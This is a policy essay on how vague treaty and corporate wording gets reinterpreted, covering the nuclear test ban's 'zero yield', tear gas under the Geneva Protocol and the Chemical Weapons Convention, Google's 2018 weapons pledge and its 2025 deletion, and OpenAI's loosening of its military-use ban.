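In March 1995, Australia proposed the wording that the treaty finally used, taking its key phrase from a 1963 ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Britain backed the proposal in April, but added that nobody should interpret the clause as stopping nuclear powers from keeping their weapons safe and reliable. Listeners took this as a reference to hydronuclear experiments.

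Pressure from outside the conference then removed that option. In June the US defence secretary, William Perry, acknowledged that Washington was considering tests with yields of up to several hundred tons, and the new French president, Jacques Chirac, announced a last series of tests in the Pacific. Shoppers in several countries boycotted French wine. Campaigners sent over 35,000 letters and messages to the White House and the Department of Energy. A panel of scientists advising the department reported that small tests would do little for the safety of existing weapons.

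On 10 August France accepted the Australian text as a "truly comprehensive" ban. The next day President Clinton promised "a true zero yield ban" and quoted the same text, which had not changed since March. Britain had hinted in April that the clause left room for small tests, but in September it told the conference that the clause should allow no test explosion involving any release of nuclear energy, "no matter how small". President Yeltsin smiled and nodded beside Clinton at a summit that October, but Russia did not formally accept a ban without thresholds until the following May.

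These statements served in place of a definition. They carry more weight than the assurances in the ABM dispute because all five nuclear powers made them to the other negotiators before anyone signed. They are also part of the drafting history, which consistently supports one reading on thresholds.

The meaning of "zero yield" remained slightly unclear. Under the American commentary, the treaty bans only explosions, and a list described as illustrative gives activities that remain legal even though they may release nuclear energy, including laser fusion and subcritical experiments. Britain's "no matter how small" sounds stricter. The usual dividing line is whether a test produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, a criterion that the Deep Cuts Commission's *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Tests* takes from State Department fact sheets. This makes hydronuclear tests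 illegal and subcritical ones legal. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats* (2025) reports that all the major negotiating parties recognise this line. The Association campaigns for the treaty, but it can cite a 2017 essay in which Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, agreed that the ban applies "whatever the yield".

### Accusations below the detection limit

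The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, and nine have not. *Key Issues for the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026) lists six that have signed it (China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States) and three that have not (India, Pakistan and North Korea). Russia ratified it but withdrew its ratification in 2023. More than 300 monitoring stations already operate, but on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty is in force.

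American critics have long connected the missing definition with cheating. In 2009, members of a congressional commission on nuclear strategy who opposed ratification complained that the treaty did not define a nuclear test, and that Russia and possibly China were apparently conducting low-yield tests. In May 2019, Lieutenant General Robert Ashley, director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said publicly that Russia was "probably" not keeping to the zero-yield standard. When a reporter asked whether Russia was actually conducting such tests, he replied that it had the capability. Russia's foreign minister called the accusation "a crude provocation".

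The United States was slower to make a firm accusation against China. In August 2019 the State Department expressed "concerns" about activity at China's Lop Nur site but did not find a violation, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. The department's April 2025 report repeated the accusation against Russia but did not mention Chinese tests, according to The War Zone's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons and Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*.

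In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, alleged at the Conference on Disarmament that China had set off a nuclear explosion at Lop Nur on 22 June 2020, using a large underground chamber to muffle the shock. Another American official said a seismic station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event that looked like a single explosion. Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty's monitoring organisation, answered that its network had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart. Both were well below the 500 tonnes of TNT at which the organisation can confidently identify a cause, as Mukhatzhanova and Alvira recount. China denied the allegation.

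The United States says Russia and China observe a looser standard on nuclear testing than its own, but neither country has publicly defended a looser reading. Both accept the rule and deny breaking it. Defining the term in the treaty would not have settled the argument, because a one-kilogram explosion could not be detected from Kazakhstan however the treaty was worded.

A looser treaty would have been easier to police, but it would also have permitted serious weapons development. In 1995 the Pentagon was pressing for a threshold of 500 tonnes, the level at which the monitoring network can now confidently identify an event's cause. Two physicists at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, calculated at the time that tests of 100 to 200 tons would let designers study fusion in new warheads. According to the Arms Control Association, the hydronuclear tests that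 may escape detection today would at most let an experienced nuclear power check a crude design with a yield in the tens of tons.

### Testing "on an equal basis"

On 30 October 2025 President Donald Trump announced on social media that he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis". He did not say whether he meant exploding warheads or test-flying the missiles that carry them. In a television interview recorded the next day he said that Russia and China were testing secretly and that the United States would test "like other countries do". Two days later, Energy Secretary Chris Wright suggested that the president meant "non-critical tests", which the treaty allows. The White House did not confirm this. By then the United States had cast the only vote against the annual UN resolution supporting the treaty, which passed with 174 votes in favour and 4 abstentions.

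In February 2026 a senior American official said that "equal basis" presumed a response to a prior standard, and that people should look to China or Russia for that standard, according to SpaceWar, a news site. This ties the American limit to Washington's assessment of what other governments do in secret, so the limit could loosen whenever an intelligence estimate changed.

No American nuclear test had followed by the autumn. In *The CTBT at 30* (2026), remarks prepared for 10 September, the Arms Control Association said that the administration had taken no active steps that year to resume explosive testing. The Association believed the White House was still exploring the option. On 30 September the NNSA (2026), the US agency responsible for nuclear warheads, set off an underground chemical explosion in Nevada to improve its ability to detect low-yield tests. A week later Atwood and Winkie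 (2026), in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, reported that the administration was pushing for the United States and China to visit each other's nuclear sites.

### "Other" gases or "similar" ones

The dispute over tear gas is older and began with a difference between the English and French texts of the Geneva Protocol of 17 June 1925, which bans the use of gas in war. The official English text, *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use in War* (1925), covers "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases". The French text, which is equally authentic, has "similaires" ("similar") instead of "other". Tear gas is certainly an "other" gas, but it is less clear that it is "similar" to a poisonous one, since it irritates the eyes and lungs and most people soon recover. The rest of the Protocol, which is barely a page long, does not settle the question. It is still in force and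 had 146 states as parties in April 2025 (Zanders, *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, 2025).

Britain adopted the broad reading early. In February 1930 the government told Parliament that the Protocol prohibited tear gases but not smoke screens, as Hansard's *Poison Gas* (1930) shows. That November it asked the other governments preparing a disarmament conference whether they agreed. Eleven did, including the Soviet Union, Japan, Italy and, most usefully, France, whose language had caused the doubt. The American delegate wanted more study. *The Position of Various Nations During the Interwar Period* (1969), a paper from the Vietnam War years, records these replies.

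The Americans then came close to agreeing. In 1932 a committee that included a US brigadier general unanimously recommended a ban on using any harmful substance against an enemy, including "lachrymatory", or tear-producing, ones. The American delegate said in January 1933 that there was "no question" of using tear gas in war, but that the United States would find it hard to give up for police work. The committee had already recommended letting countries make it for that purpose. The draft disarmament convention included an article banning wartime use, and the conference's General Commission accepted the article. The conference then failed, so the clarification was never adopted.

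### Vietnam and the order of 1975

The United States had signed the Protocol but not ratified it when its forces used tear gas in Vietnam, partly to drive fighters out of tunnels and bunkers. In 1966 Hungary argued at the United Nations that this broke the Protocol, and the United States replied that the Protocol did not apply to nontoxic gases or herbicides. According to NTI's *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, the General Assembly's final resolution called on states to observe the Protocol's "principles and objectives". Both sides could accept that wording because it left open whether those principles covered tear gas. In December 1969 the Assembly declared, by 80 votes to 3, that the Protocol covered all chemical agents of warfare with direct toxic effects on people, animals or plants. The United States, Australia and Portugal voted against.

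Two months later Britain changed its position. Its foreign secretary, Michael Stewart, told Parliament that CS, a modern tear gas, was so much less harmful than the gases of 1930 that it fell outside the Protocol. The British authorities had begun using CS in Northern Ireland the year before. The government kept its 1930 statement and still applied it to the older gases.

The U.S. Senate Foreign Relations Committee had held up the Protocol for years because the administration insisted on its narrow reading. President Gerald Ford kept that reading as the legal position but gave up most wartime use of tear gas as a matter of policy. The Senate relied on that policy when it consented to the Protocol in December 1974, and the United States ratified it the next year. In April 1975 Ford wrote the policy into Executive Order 11850, which renounced the first use of tear gas in war except to save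 lives in defensive situations, such as controlling rioting prisoners of war, rescuing downed aircrew, and responding when an enemy hides an attack behind civilians. Neither side had to give up its reading of "other gases", and a later president could have revoked the order without the Senate's consent.

### "As a method of warfare"

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 covers tear gas as a riot control agent, which it defines as a chemical that quickly causes irritation or disabling effects that pass soon after exposure ends. Its members promise not to use riot control agents "as a method of warfare", but the convention permits toxic chemicals for "law enforcement including domestic riot control". It defines neither "method of warfare" nor "law enforcement".

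This leaves the rule unclear when soldiers act somewhat like police. The United States holds that the uses Ford's order allows are not methods of warfare. When the Senate approved the Convention in 1997, it required the president to keep the order in place.

The exception for law enforcement left the more dangerous gap, because its wording isn't limited to tear gas. In October 2002 armed Chechens seized a theatre in Moscow. Russian forces pumped in an aerosol of fentanyl-type drugs, which act on the central nervous system, killing more than 120 hostages. Russia could describe the operation as law enforcement, and other governments feared that armies would use the same justification to develop such drugs.

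The Convention's member states did not tighten the exception until December 2021, when they decided, by 85 votes to 10 with 33 abstentions, that using aerosols of chemicals that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement under the Convention. Russia voted against. The decision did not change the treatment of tear gas. Under the International Law Commission's conclusions, a conference of this kind can express the parties' agreement on what their treaty means only if they agree in substance. Because ten members objected, the decision clearly shows how most voting members read the exception but is weak evidence that Russia is bound by that reading.

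The wording on tear gas has proved clear enough in Ukraine. In November 2024 the Convention's inspection body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, reported finding the tear gas CS in a grenade and in soil from a trench on the front line. It reported CS in samples from the front twice more in the first half of 2025. Its missions had no mandate to determine who had used the gas. In May 2024 the United States had accused Russia of using riot control agents as a method of warfare, which Russia denied.

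Using tear gas to drive soldiers out of a trench isn't police work, and none of the exceptions in Ford's order covers it. It is close to what American forces did in Vietnam. Under the 1925 Geneva Protocol, Russia could have used the American argument that nontoxic gases were legal. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention rules out that argument, so Russia has had to deny using the gas this way.

### Would there have been a treaty without the gap?

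Defenders of constructive ambiguity usually argue that the alternative to a vague treaty is no treaty. Critics answer that vague wording only postpones the disagreement until one side has an interest in the looser reading. The nuclear test and tear gas cases support the defenders' argument to different degrees.

The test ban is weak evidence that leaving terms undefined helps states agree. Four nuclear powers wanted the wording left open, but the talks stalled while it was, because non-nuclear states suspected their reasons. UNIDIR judges that many negotiators might have tolerated hydronuclear experiments in mid-1994 but would not have a year later. The states reached agreement after the powers announced what the words would mean. Leaving out a technical definition did avoid a long dispute over reactors and lasers, and it has done less harm than its critics claim. The accusations since 2019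 persist mainly because nobody can inspect the sites. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the NNSA, proposed that the United States, Russia and China observe one another's subcritical experiments with radiation detectors, which would directly address the inspection problem.

The defence does not really apply to the Geneva Protocol, because nothing suggests that the mismatch between the English "other" and the French "similaires" won anyone's signature, and five years later France itself read the ban broadly. The mismatch looks more like an accident that governments later found convenient. It would have been easy to settle in 1933, when the American delegate said his country had no wish to use tear gas in war, but by 1966 the United States was using it in Vietnam.

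The Chemical Weapons Convention is the strongest example in favor of vague wording. The Senate would probably have rejected a flat ban on tear gas in armed conflict, judging by the condition it imposed in 1997, and the Convention would then have begun without one of the two countries with the largest chemical arsenals. But member states took 19 years after the Moscow siege to narrow the exception for "law enforcement". They could do so only by publishing an interpretation of the term, which opponents could not block. Opponents could have blocked a change to the text, because a single negative vote defeats an amendment under the Convention's rules.

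## Google's 2018 weapons pledge, its reading and its removal

Google wrote its weapons pledge alone in 2018, after its own employees demanded it. In the treaty disputes, by contrast, governments could object to one another's readings.

Google employees were angry about Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 and used machine learning to pick out objects in drone footage. Google supplied some of the software and said it only flagged images for people to check, for "non-offensive" uses. About 4,000 employees signed a petition for a clear policy that neither Google nor its contractors "will ever build warfare technology", The Quint reported. By mid-April 2018 Google was reportedly drafting ethical principles (Meyer, 2018, *Google Is Reportedly Drafting ‘Ethical Principles’ After Employee Fury*). Dozens of workers resigned in May (Kelleher, 2018, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to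 Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*). Google then said it would let its Maven contract lapse in 2019.

On 7 June 2018 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, set out the principles in a blog post titled *AI at Google: our principles*. The post lists seven objectives, such as being socially beneficial, and then "AI applications we will not pursue". The second item on that list rules out weapons or other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly ...".

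### What each word lets through

The pledge's phrase "principal purpose" excludes anything that Google builds mainly for something else. A cloud server or a program that recognises objects in photographs has no single purpose, so this wording permits it even when the buyer is an army. Within days of the pledge, Irina Raicu, who directs internet ethics at Santa Clara University, observed in the university's *Google CEO* (2018) that armed forces may repurpose AI made for something else. She asked what responsibility a developer keeps after release.

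If "implementation" means how a technology is used, the ban covers an image recogniser built for ordinary purposes once an army wires it into a gun sight. But "principal" seems to modify "implementation" too, so a model that an army uses mostly for paperwork and occasionally for strikes would still be allowed. Google also promised only not to "design or deploy" such technologies, so if the army does the deploying, Google can argue that it just sold a tool.

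Google wrote the pledge because of Maven, but the word "directly" means the pledge does not clearly rule out Maven. The software flagged objects for an analyst to look at, and other people would decide whether an object was a target and whether to fire. Anyone who wanted to keep the contract could have called Google's contribution indirect.

The phrase "injury to people" is also unclear. Code that shuts down a power station may injure nobody directly, and an interceptor destroys missiles rather than people. Whether Google could have worked on the interceptor depends on what "whose principal purpose" describes. If it describes only "other technologies", the pledge rules out all weapons. If it also describes "weapons", the pledge allows weapons meant for destroying objects. The first reading is probably better, because Pichai wrote further down that Google was "not developing AI for use in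 weapons". However, the word "other" supports the second, because it treats weapons as one example of technology made for hurting people.

In the same sentence, Pichai said Google would keep working with governments and armed forces "in many other areas", among them cybersecurity, training, military recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. An interpreter following the Vienna Convention would count this as context, and it rules out reading "weapons" as "anything military". Pichai's examples are all some distance from the fighting, but he introduced them with "include", so the list was not exhaustive.

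The seventh objective also gave Google room for interpretation. In it, Google promised to weigh likely uses by several factors, including whether it was "providing general-purpose tools, integrating tools for customers, or developing custom solutions". Pichai did not exempt general-purpose tools from the ban, but a reviewer who wanted to approve a sale of them could cite this wording as a reason to treat the sale leniently.

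Google's pledge was narrower than the employees' petition on every point. The petition asked for a permanent ban on warfare technology, covering both Google and its contractors. The pledge covered only a class of weapons and only Google itself, and the version in Google's *AI Principles* ends with the warning that "this list may evolve". Kelleher's headline called the pledge vague on the day it appeared, and The Next Web's *Google’s principles for developing AI aren’t good enough* (2018) said it had "more wiggle room than a pair of clown pants". That criticism is a little unfair, because the pledge ruled out a guidance system for a bomb under any reading, however large its claimed benefits.

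### Practice under the 2018 words

Google set up an internal review to apply the principles, but outsiders could see only the resulting deals. In December 2018 Google said it had completed more than 100 reviews and was holding back a general facial recognition service. Former employees who had worked on the reviews told WIRED in February 2025 that the work was sometimes difficult, because people interpreted the principles differently and senior managers pressed them to put business first.

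Two Pentagon cloud contracts are the nearest thing to a controlled comparison, because the customer and the kind of service were much the same and Google's weapons clause had not changed. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the competition for the first, worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure that the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some of the necessary security certifications. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), Alex Turner, a research scientist who later left Google in protest at its military work, credits the principles with the withdrawal. In December 2022 Google accepted a place, with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, in the successor contract, worth up to $9 billion. This looks like drift in how Google read the clause, though a defender could say that with four suppliers Google was free to leave objectionable jobs to the others.

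Project Nimbus is the harder case. Under this $1.2 billion contract, signed in 2021, Google and Amazon provide cloud services to the Israeli government. Four months before signing, Google officials worried that the services might contribute to human rights violations, according to a New York Times report that Newsio (2025) summarises. In public, Google said that Nimbus was for ministries that ran ordinary workloads on its commercial cloud and had agreed to its terms of service. It said the work was not "directed at" highly sensitive, classified or military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence services.

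In *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, Biddle (2026) instead describes Nimbus as a contract that supplies Israel's military and top weapons manufacturers with advanced AI tools. Both descriptions could be literally true. Like "principal purpose" in the pledge, "directed at" describes the seller's intent, which may differ from the buyer's. The reference to terms of service also makes the customer responsible for staying within the limits. If a unit used Google's image recognition to sort surveillance footage, that would raise roughly the same question as Maven, and Google's description doesn't answer it.

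### DeepMind's older promise

Some of the sharpest objections came from DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014. According to Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis has said that the purchase agreement barred the use of any DeepMind technology for "military or intelligence purposes". This restriction is much broader than the 2018 pledge and lacks its qualifier "principal". It covers an army's payroll system as well as a missile.

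The DeepMind protection was also a contract clause, which should be the firmest kind of commitment. But the founders who had negotiated it went to work for Google, and after the sale nobody independent of Google had an obvious reason to enforce it. According to TIME, the protection "quietly disappeared" over several corporate restructurings. After Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group in 2023, it would have been difficult in any case to say which technology was DeepMind's.

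In 2018 DeepMind also signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Hassabis signed it personally, as did Jeff Dean, later Google's chief scientist. Nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter in May 2024 asking Google to end its contracts with military organisations, TIME reported that August, but Google kept the contracts.

### The deletion of 4 February 2025

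On 4 February 2025, Google removed from its principles page the list of applications it would not pursue. Love, Solon and Alba (2025) used screenshots of the old version in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*. When they asked Google for comment, a spokesperson sent them the company's blog post from that day.

The post, Google's *Responsible AI*, is by James Manyika, a senior vice-president, and Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind until he became its chairman in August 2026, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). It begins with an annual progress report and an updated safety framework, and reaches the principles about halfway down. It says Google is refocusing the principles on three "core tenets": bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. It does not mention that Google had removed the bans. In a letter to Pichai,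 Senator Markey's office (2025) pointed out the omission and objected that Google no longer gave any guidelines on what it would or would not develop.

Manyika and Hassabis gave several reasons for the change. AI had gone from a niche research topic to a technology as pervasive as mobile phones. Governments and international bodies had published common frameworks that companies could follow. They also cited a global competition for leadership in AI, in which they thought democracies should lead.

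Google replaced the list with a promise of "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to align its work with user goals, social responsibility, international law and human rights, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) called this an "almost meaningless reference to human rights" compared with the old ban on technologies whose purpose contravened them. The phrase "user goals" is also odd because, when the user is an army, those goals are what the old list limited.

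"Our values and our intent has not changed," Hassabis said that month in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025). In April he went further in TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*: "Nothing's changed about our principles." He said the fundamental thing had always been that the benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm. Turner replies that Hassabis cannot have both removed the prohibitions and left the principles unchanged.

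Hassabis had some basis for what he said. The 2018 list does include the test of benefits against risks, in nearly the same words. But the test belongs to the first item, on technologies likely to cause overall harm, which let Google proceed if the benefits were large enough. The separate item on weapons has no such exception. Much of the 2025 text comes from 2018, without the prohibitions. Google applied the balancing test from the first item to everything, and moved the distinction between custom work and general-purpose technology from a factor under the seventh objective to a main consideration.

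Google replaced the text of its pledge, and Hassabis then defended the new text as though it were an interpretation of the old one. If Google had instead announced that the old words had always permitted a balancing of benefits, that would have been a reinterpretation like the one Sofaer attempted with the ABM Treaty, and a poor one. Google (2026) still reported that the principles guided its work, after an update "to reflect our latest understanding" of AI's opportunities and risks.

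### From prototypes to classified networks

In July 2025, five months after the deletion, Google signed a contract worth up to $200 million to build AI prototypes for the Pentagon. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed similar ones. Some of the terms are public because The Intercept sued for them. According to its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, the companies agreed to build tools to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making" and to refine their models for areas including intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and "autonomous systems". Google also agreed to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI and to run seminars on responsible deployment.

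Cybersecurity was on Pichai's 2018 list of military work that Google would continue. The other work is much closer to combat than veterans' healthcare, which was also on the list. Building prototypes for one customer also looks like "developing custom solutions", the deepest kind of involvement among the factors in the 2018 principles. This doesn't prove that Google would have broken the old pledge, because "autonomous systems" could mean a self-driving supply truck. The government blacked out the deliverables that later amendments added.

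The next agreement covered classified work. The Information reported it in late April 2026, and Free Malaysia Today's *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon* (2026) carries Reuters' summary. The Pentagon may use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose", a version of the "any lawful use" standard that eight suppliers, Google among them, had accepted by May. Google has not published the contract, and Reuters could not verify the report. The version of the story in The Jerusalem Post gives three further terms:

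- The parties agree that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" mass surveillance at home or autonomous weapons, and the clause counts choosing targets as part of the latter. It ends with a qualifier: "without appropriate human oversight and control".
- The agreement gives Google no right "to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making".
- Google must help to adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

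The first term is weak as a limit. "Not intended" describes a state of mind, and "should not" is advisory, whereas a drafter who wanted an obligation would normally write "shall not". Turner considers the term non-binding, and critics make a similar complaint in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). A lawyer for Google could answer that "the parties agree" must have some effect, since American tribunals dislike readings that make a clause meaningless. Even so, the qualifier at the end permits an autonomous weapon that has "appropriate" oversight, and perhaps mass surveillance too, depending on how much of the term it modifies. The 2018 list made no exception for human oversight.

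The new clause is more precise than the old pledge in one respect, because it names target selection, a step that the pledge's phrase "directly facilitate" had left open to argument. But the second term prevents Google from insisting on its own view of what counts as target selection or appropriate oversight, and the third may require its engineers to loosen filters that would otherwise block a request.

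Google said it remained committed to the consensus against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weaponry "without appropriate human oversight". It also described the arrangement as API access to its commercial models, meaning that customers' software sends requests to a model through a standard interface. Turner guesses that the models run on servers inside a secure military facility with no connection back to Google. If so, the description would be accurate, but Google would seldom learn of a use it might want to object to.

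### Which moved further

Google's deletion of the list in 2025 changed the pledge more than reinterpretation had before then, although Google had already been selling cloud services to the Pentagon and Israel for years. Pichai had said when he announced the pledge that military work would continue, and a cloud contract was as much a general-purpose tool in 2018 as in 2022. Google's reviewers mostly used gaps that had been in the wording from the start. Their answer changed most clearly between the two Pentagon cloud contracts, and Nimbus, the Israeli contract, probably stretched the pledge furthest. There is no public evidence that Google built anything before 2025 to choose targets or steer a munition. The deletion removed the only sentence that could stop such a project regardless of its benefits.

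Google's practice changed more slowly than its policy. In early 2026 it advanced in a $100 million Pentagon contest for voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, then withdrew on 11 February. Its official reason was a lack of "resourcing", but Bloomberg, quoted by Turner, saw records that referred to an internal ethics review. A year after Google removed the ban, its reviewers were apparently still turning down an obvious weapons project. The New York Times reported in March that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on a company that had dropped Maven and might back out again.

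The classified agreement weakened Google's review more than deleting the pledge had. Reviewers could read a description of the drone contest and refuse to take part, but an agreement covering any lawful purpose doesn't specify the uses. As Turner points out, Google cannot weigh the benefits and harms of uses it doesn't know about.

Google could perhaps have signed even this agreement under the 2018 wording, because the principal purpose of Gemini, its main AI model, is not to injure anyone, and the Pentagon deploys it. But Google would have had to defend that reading in public while still publishing a list of applications it would not pursue.

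Employees objected again, with less effect than in 2018. About 250 signed a petition asking Dean to stop any deal that crossed their red lines, and more than 600 signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse classified work. Turner learned of the agreement from a group chat and left in June. Dean left in August to found a company, and no public evidence connects his departure to the Pentagon. Biddle reports that Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer, stopped work the day after the announcement and resigned in October. Fortune (2026) lists the "very public fight" with staff over defence contracts among the laboratory's troubles that year.

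### Should democracies lead?

Google's main argument for dropping the list is about who will build powerful AI if democracies hold back. Manyika and Hassabis wrote that companies and governments that share values such as freedom, equality and respect for human rights should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security". Hassabis told Axios that Western democratic values were under threat and that Google was "duty bound" to help where it was uniquely suited. He mentioned defences against AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks. He also said that large language models had become a widely available commodity since Google wrote its pledge.

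The last two points are in tension. If comparable models are available everywhere, Google's help is not unique, and a democratic army would lose little if Google refused to help. Hassabis added that he still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, "but some countries are building them".

The argument also concerns which customers to supply, whereas the 2018 list restricted the kinds of technology Google would supply. A company could accept the argument fully and sell only to democracies, yet keep a ban on surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", which Google dropped along with its weapons ban. Amnesty International's *Google’s Shameful Decision to Reverse its Ban on AI for Weapons* (2025) called the decision a "dangerous precedent" and warned about mass surveillance. *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), from the American privacy group EPIC, objected that Google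 had broken a promise it made in response to the outcry over Maven. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023, speculated that the company feared the Trump administration would treat it badly if it refused to make weapons, though he said he had no inside information.

Turner grants Hassabis's whole premise, including that the free world might lose without autonomous weapons, but replies that Google could still choose which uses to support. Turner wrote a 25-page framework showing how and sent it to Hassabis in April 2026. It would have allowed missile defence, logistics and much intelligence analysis, and required human control over each use of force against a target. If the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful use", Google would ask to see the legal memoranda and decline the uses that failed its standards. Hassabis passed the framework to senior policy staff, but Turner never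 received a verdict.

Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have refused these terms and that xAI would have supplied the Pentagon anyway. Turner hoped that an early refusal might let Google form a coalition with OpenAI and Anthropic, but OpenAI had already made its own deal by the time Google signed.

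## How OpenAI and Meta loosened their bans on military use, 2024–2025

Google's 2018 list covered only certain weapons. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Meta, which owns Facebook, banned all military use of their models in their usage policies. Both companies loosened these bans in 2024, before Google deleted its list.

### OpenAI drops the word "military"

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023) disallowed "activity that has high risk of physical harm". Until 10 January 2024, the examples under that heading included "weapons development" and "military and warfare", according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). OpenAI then rewrote the page. The new version prohibited using the service "to harm yourself or others", with "develop or use weapons" as an example, and no longer included the words "military and warfare".

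OpenAI did not announce the removal. The changelog at the foot of its *Usage policies* (2026) records only that the January 2024 update made the policies "clearer" and added "more service-specific guidance". The new rule was broader in one respect, because it covered the use of weapons as well as their development, but it no longer excluded military customers as such.

OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix told The Intercept that the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember, and that "Don't harm others" was "broad yet easily grasped". Felix would not say whether the harm rule covered all military use, but said that nobody, including the military, could use the technology to develop or use weapons, injure people or destroy property.

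In a later email, Felix gave a second reason, which probably explains more of the policy change. OpenAI wanted to do some national security work, such as building cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The company told The Washington Times (2024) that it "was not clear" whether its old ban on "military" uses would have allowed this work.

That doubt had some basis. The DARPA project was meant to secure open-source software that civilian infrastructure depends on, so arguably it carried no high risk of physical harm and never came under that heading. But OpenAI had probably listed "military and warfare" because it regarded all such work as risky. Either way, it could have announced the lenient reading or written an exception for defensive cybersecurity. Instead it deleted the whole category, which also allowed all other military work that doesn't involve hurting people.

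The critics The Intercept consulted focused on that wider opening. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, thought the change from "military and warfare" to "weapons" left room to support an army's operations without developing weapons in the narrow sense. Suchman called it disingenuous to separate a weapon from the command systems around it. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written about military risks with OpenAI researchers, objected that the new policy stressed flexibility and compliance with the law, even though much of warfare is lawful. Khlaaf's point fits the January text less well than Suchman's, because OpenAI still banned using weapons even where the law permitted it.

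It is also unclear how much OpenAI's old ban had restrained anyone. In 2023, OpenAI would not tell The Intercept whether it intended to enforce the ban, and some US military personnel appeared to be using custom versions of ChatGPT for paperwork.

### Shooting down drones

Fortune's *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (2024) reports that by October 2024, OpenAI was seeking military uses it had forbidden a year earlier. In a national security post that month, OpenAI still said its policies prohibited causing harm.

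On 4 December 2024, OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, an American company that makes weapons and military surveillance systems. The press release, *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (ASDNews, 2024), describes a plan to help American and allied forces "detect, assess and respond to potentially lethal aerial threats", mainly drones. *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (Axios, 2024) reports that the companies would train OpenAI's models on Anduril's data about drone threats and operations. Quartz reported that the models would then quickly piece together urgent information and reduce human operators' workload.

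In a statement quoted by Futurism, OpenAI said the partnership was "consistent with our policies" and did not involve using its technology "to develop systems designed to harm others". Its policy at the time banned developing or using weapons, but the statement avoided the word "weapons" and referred to harming people instead. An anti-drone system fits that wording because its target is a machine.

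The wording offers some support for this. OpenAI had listed weapons as an example of harming "yourself or others", so the example might not cover a device that injures nobody. But Felix had named weapons, injury and the destruction of property as separate things that OpenAI disallowed, and a hostile drone is somebody's property, though the drafters were surely not thinking of enemy drones when they protected property. Still, nobody reading the January rule without other background would guess that it allowed OpenAI to help an arms maker direct its air defences.

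"Designed to" also focuses on the builder's intentions, as "principal purpose" did in Google's pledge. The press release lists "legacy manned platforms", meaning aircraft with people in them, among the threats to allied forces. The partnership's stated focus was on unmanned aircraft, but software that tracks those would need little change to track manned ones.

This doesn't make the partnership a bad idea. Attack drones kill soldiers, and many people who oppose AI weapons would accept a defence against them. OpenAI could have written an exception for such defences into its policy and justified it there. Instead, it came close to reinterpreting the words it had adopted in January.

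### From "warfighting" to approved exceptions

In June 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI a one-year contract worth up to $200 million, the company's first formal contract with the department, according to Quartz's *OpenAI just got a $200 million U.S. defense contract*. The work could range from military healthcare to cyber defence. McKay's *OpenAI Awarded $200M US Defense Contract, Announces OpenAI for Government* quotes the Pentagon's announcement, which called for prototypes in "both warfighting and enterprise domains", where "enterprise" means administrative work. OpenAI had deleted a similar word, "warfare", from its usage policy seventeen months earlier. Its ban on weapons remained, but the public description of the contract did not explain which warfighting tasks the ban would permit.

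OpenAI rewrote its weapons clause that autumn. Its *Usage policies* (2025), in force from 29 October, prohibit using its services for "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons or CBRNE" (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive). The ban was now a separate item rather than an example of harm. This undercut the argument for the Anduril partnership, because an interceptor missile is a conventional weapon regardless of its target.

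A second new item barred use for national security or intelligence purposes "without our review and approval". An air force clerk who had been free to use ChatGPT for office work since January 2024 might now need permission, so the policy as written had become stricter. But it was unclear whether approval under the second item also lifted the weapons ban. Only the second item mentioned approval, so the careful reading is that it did not.

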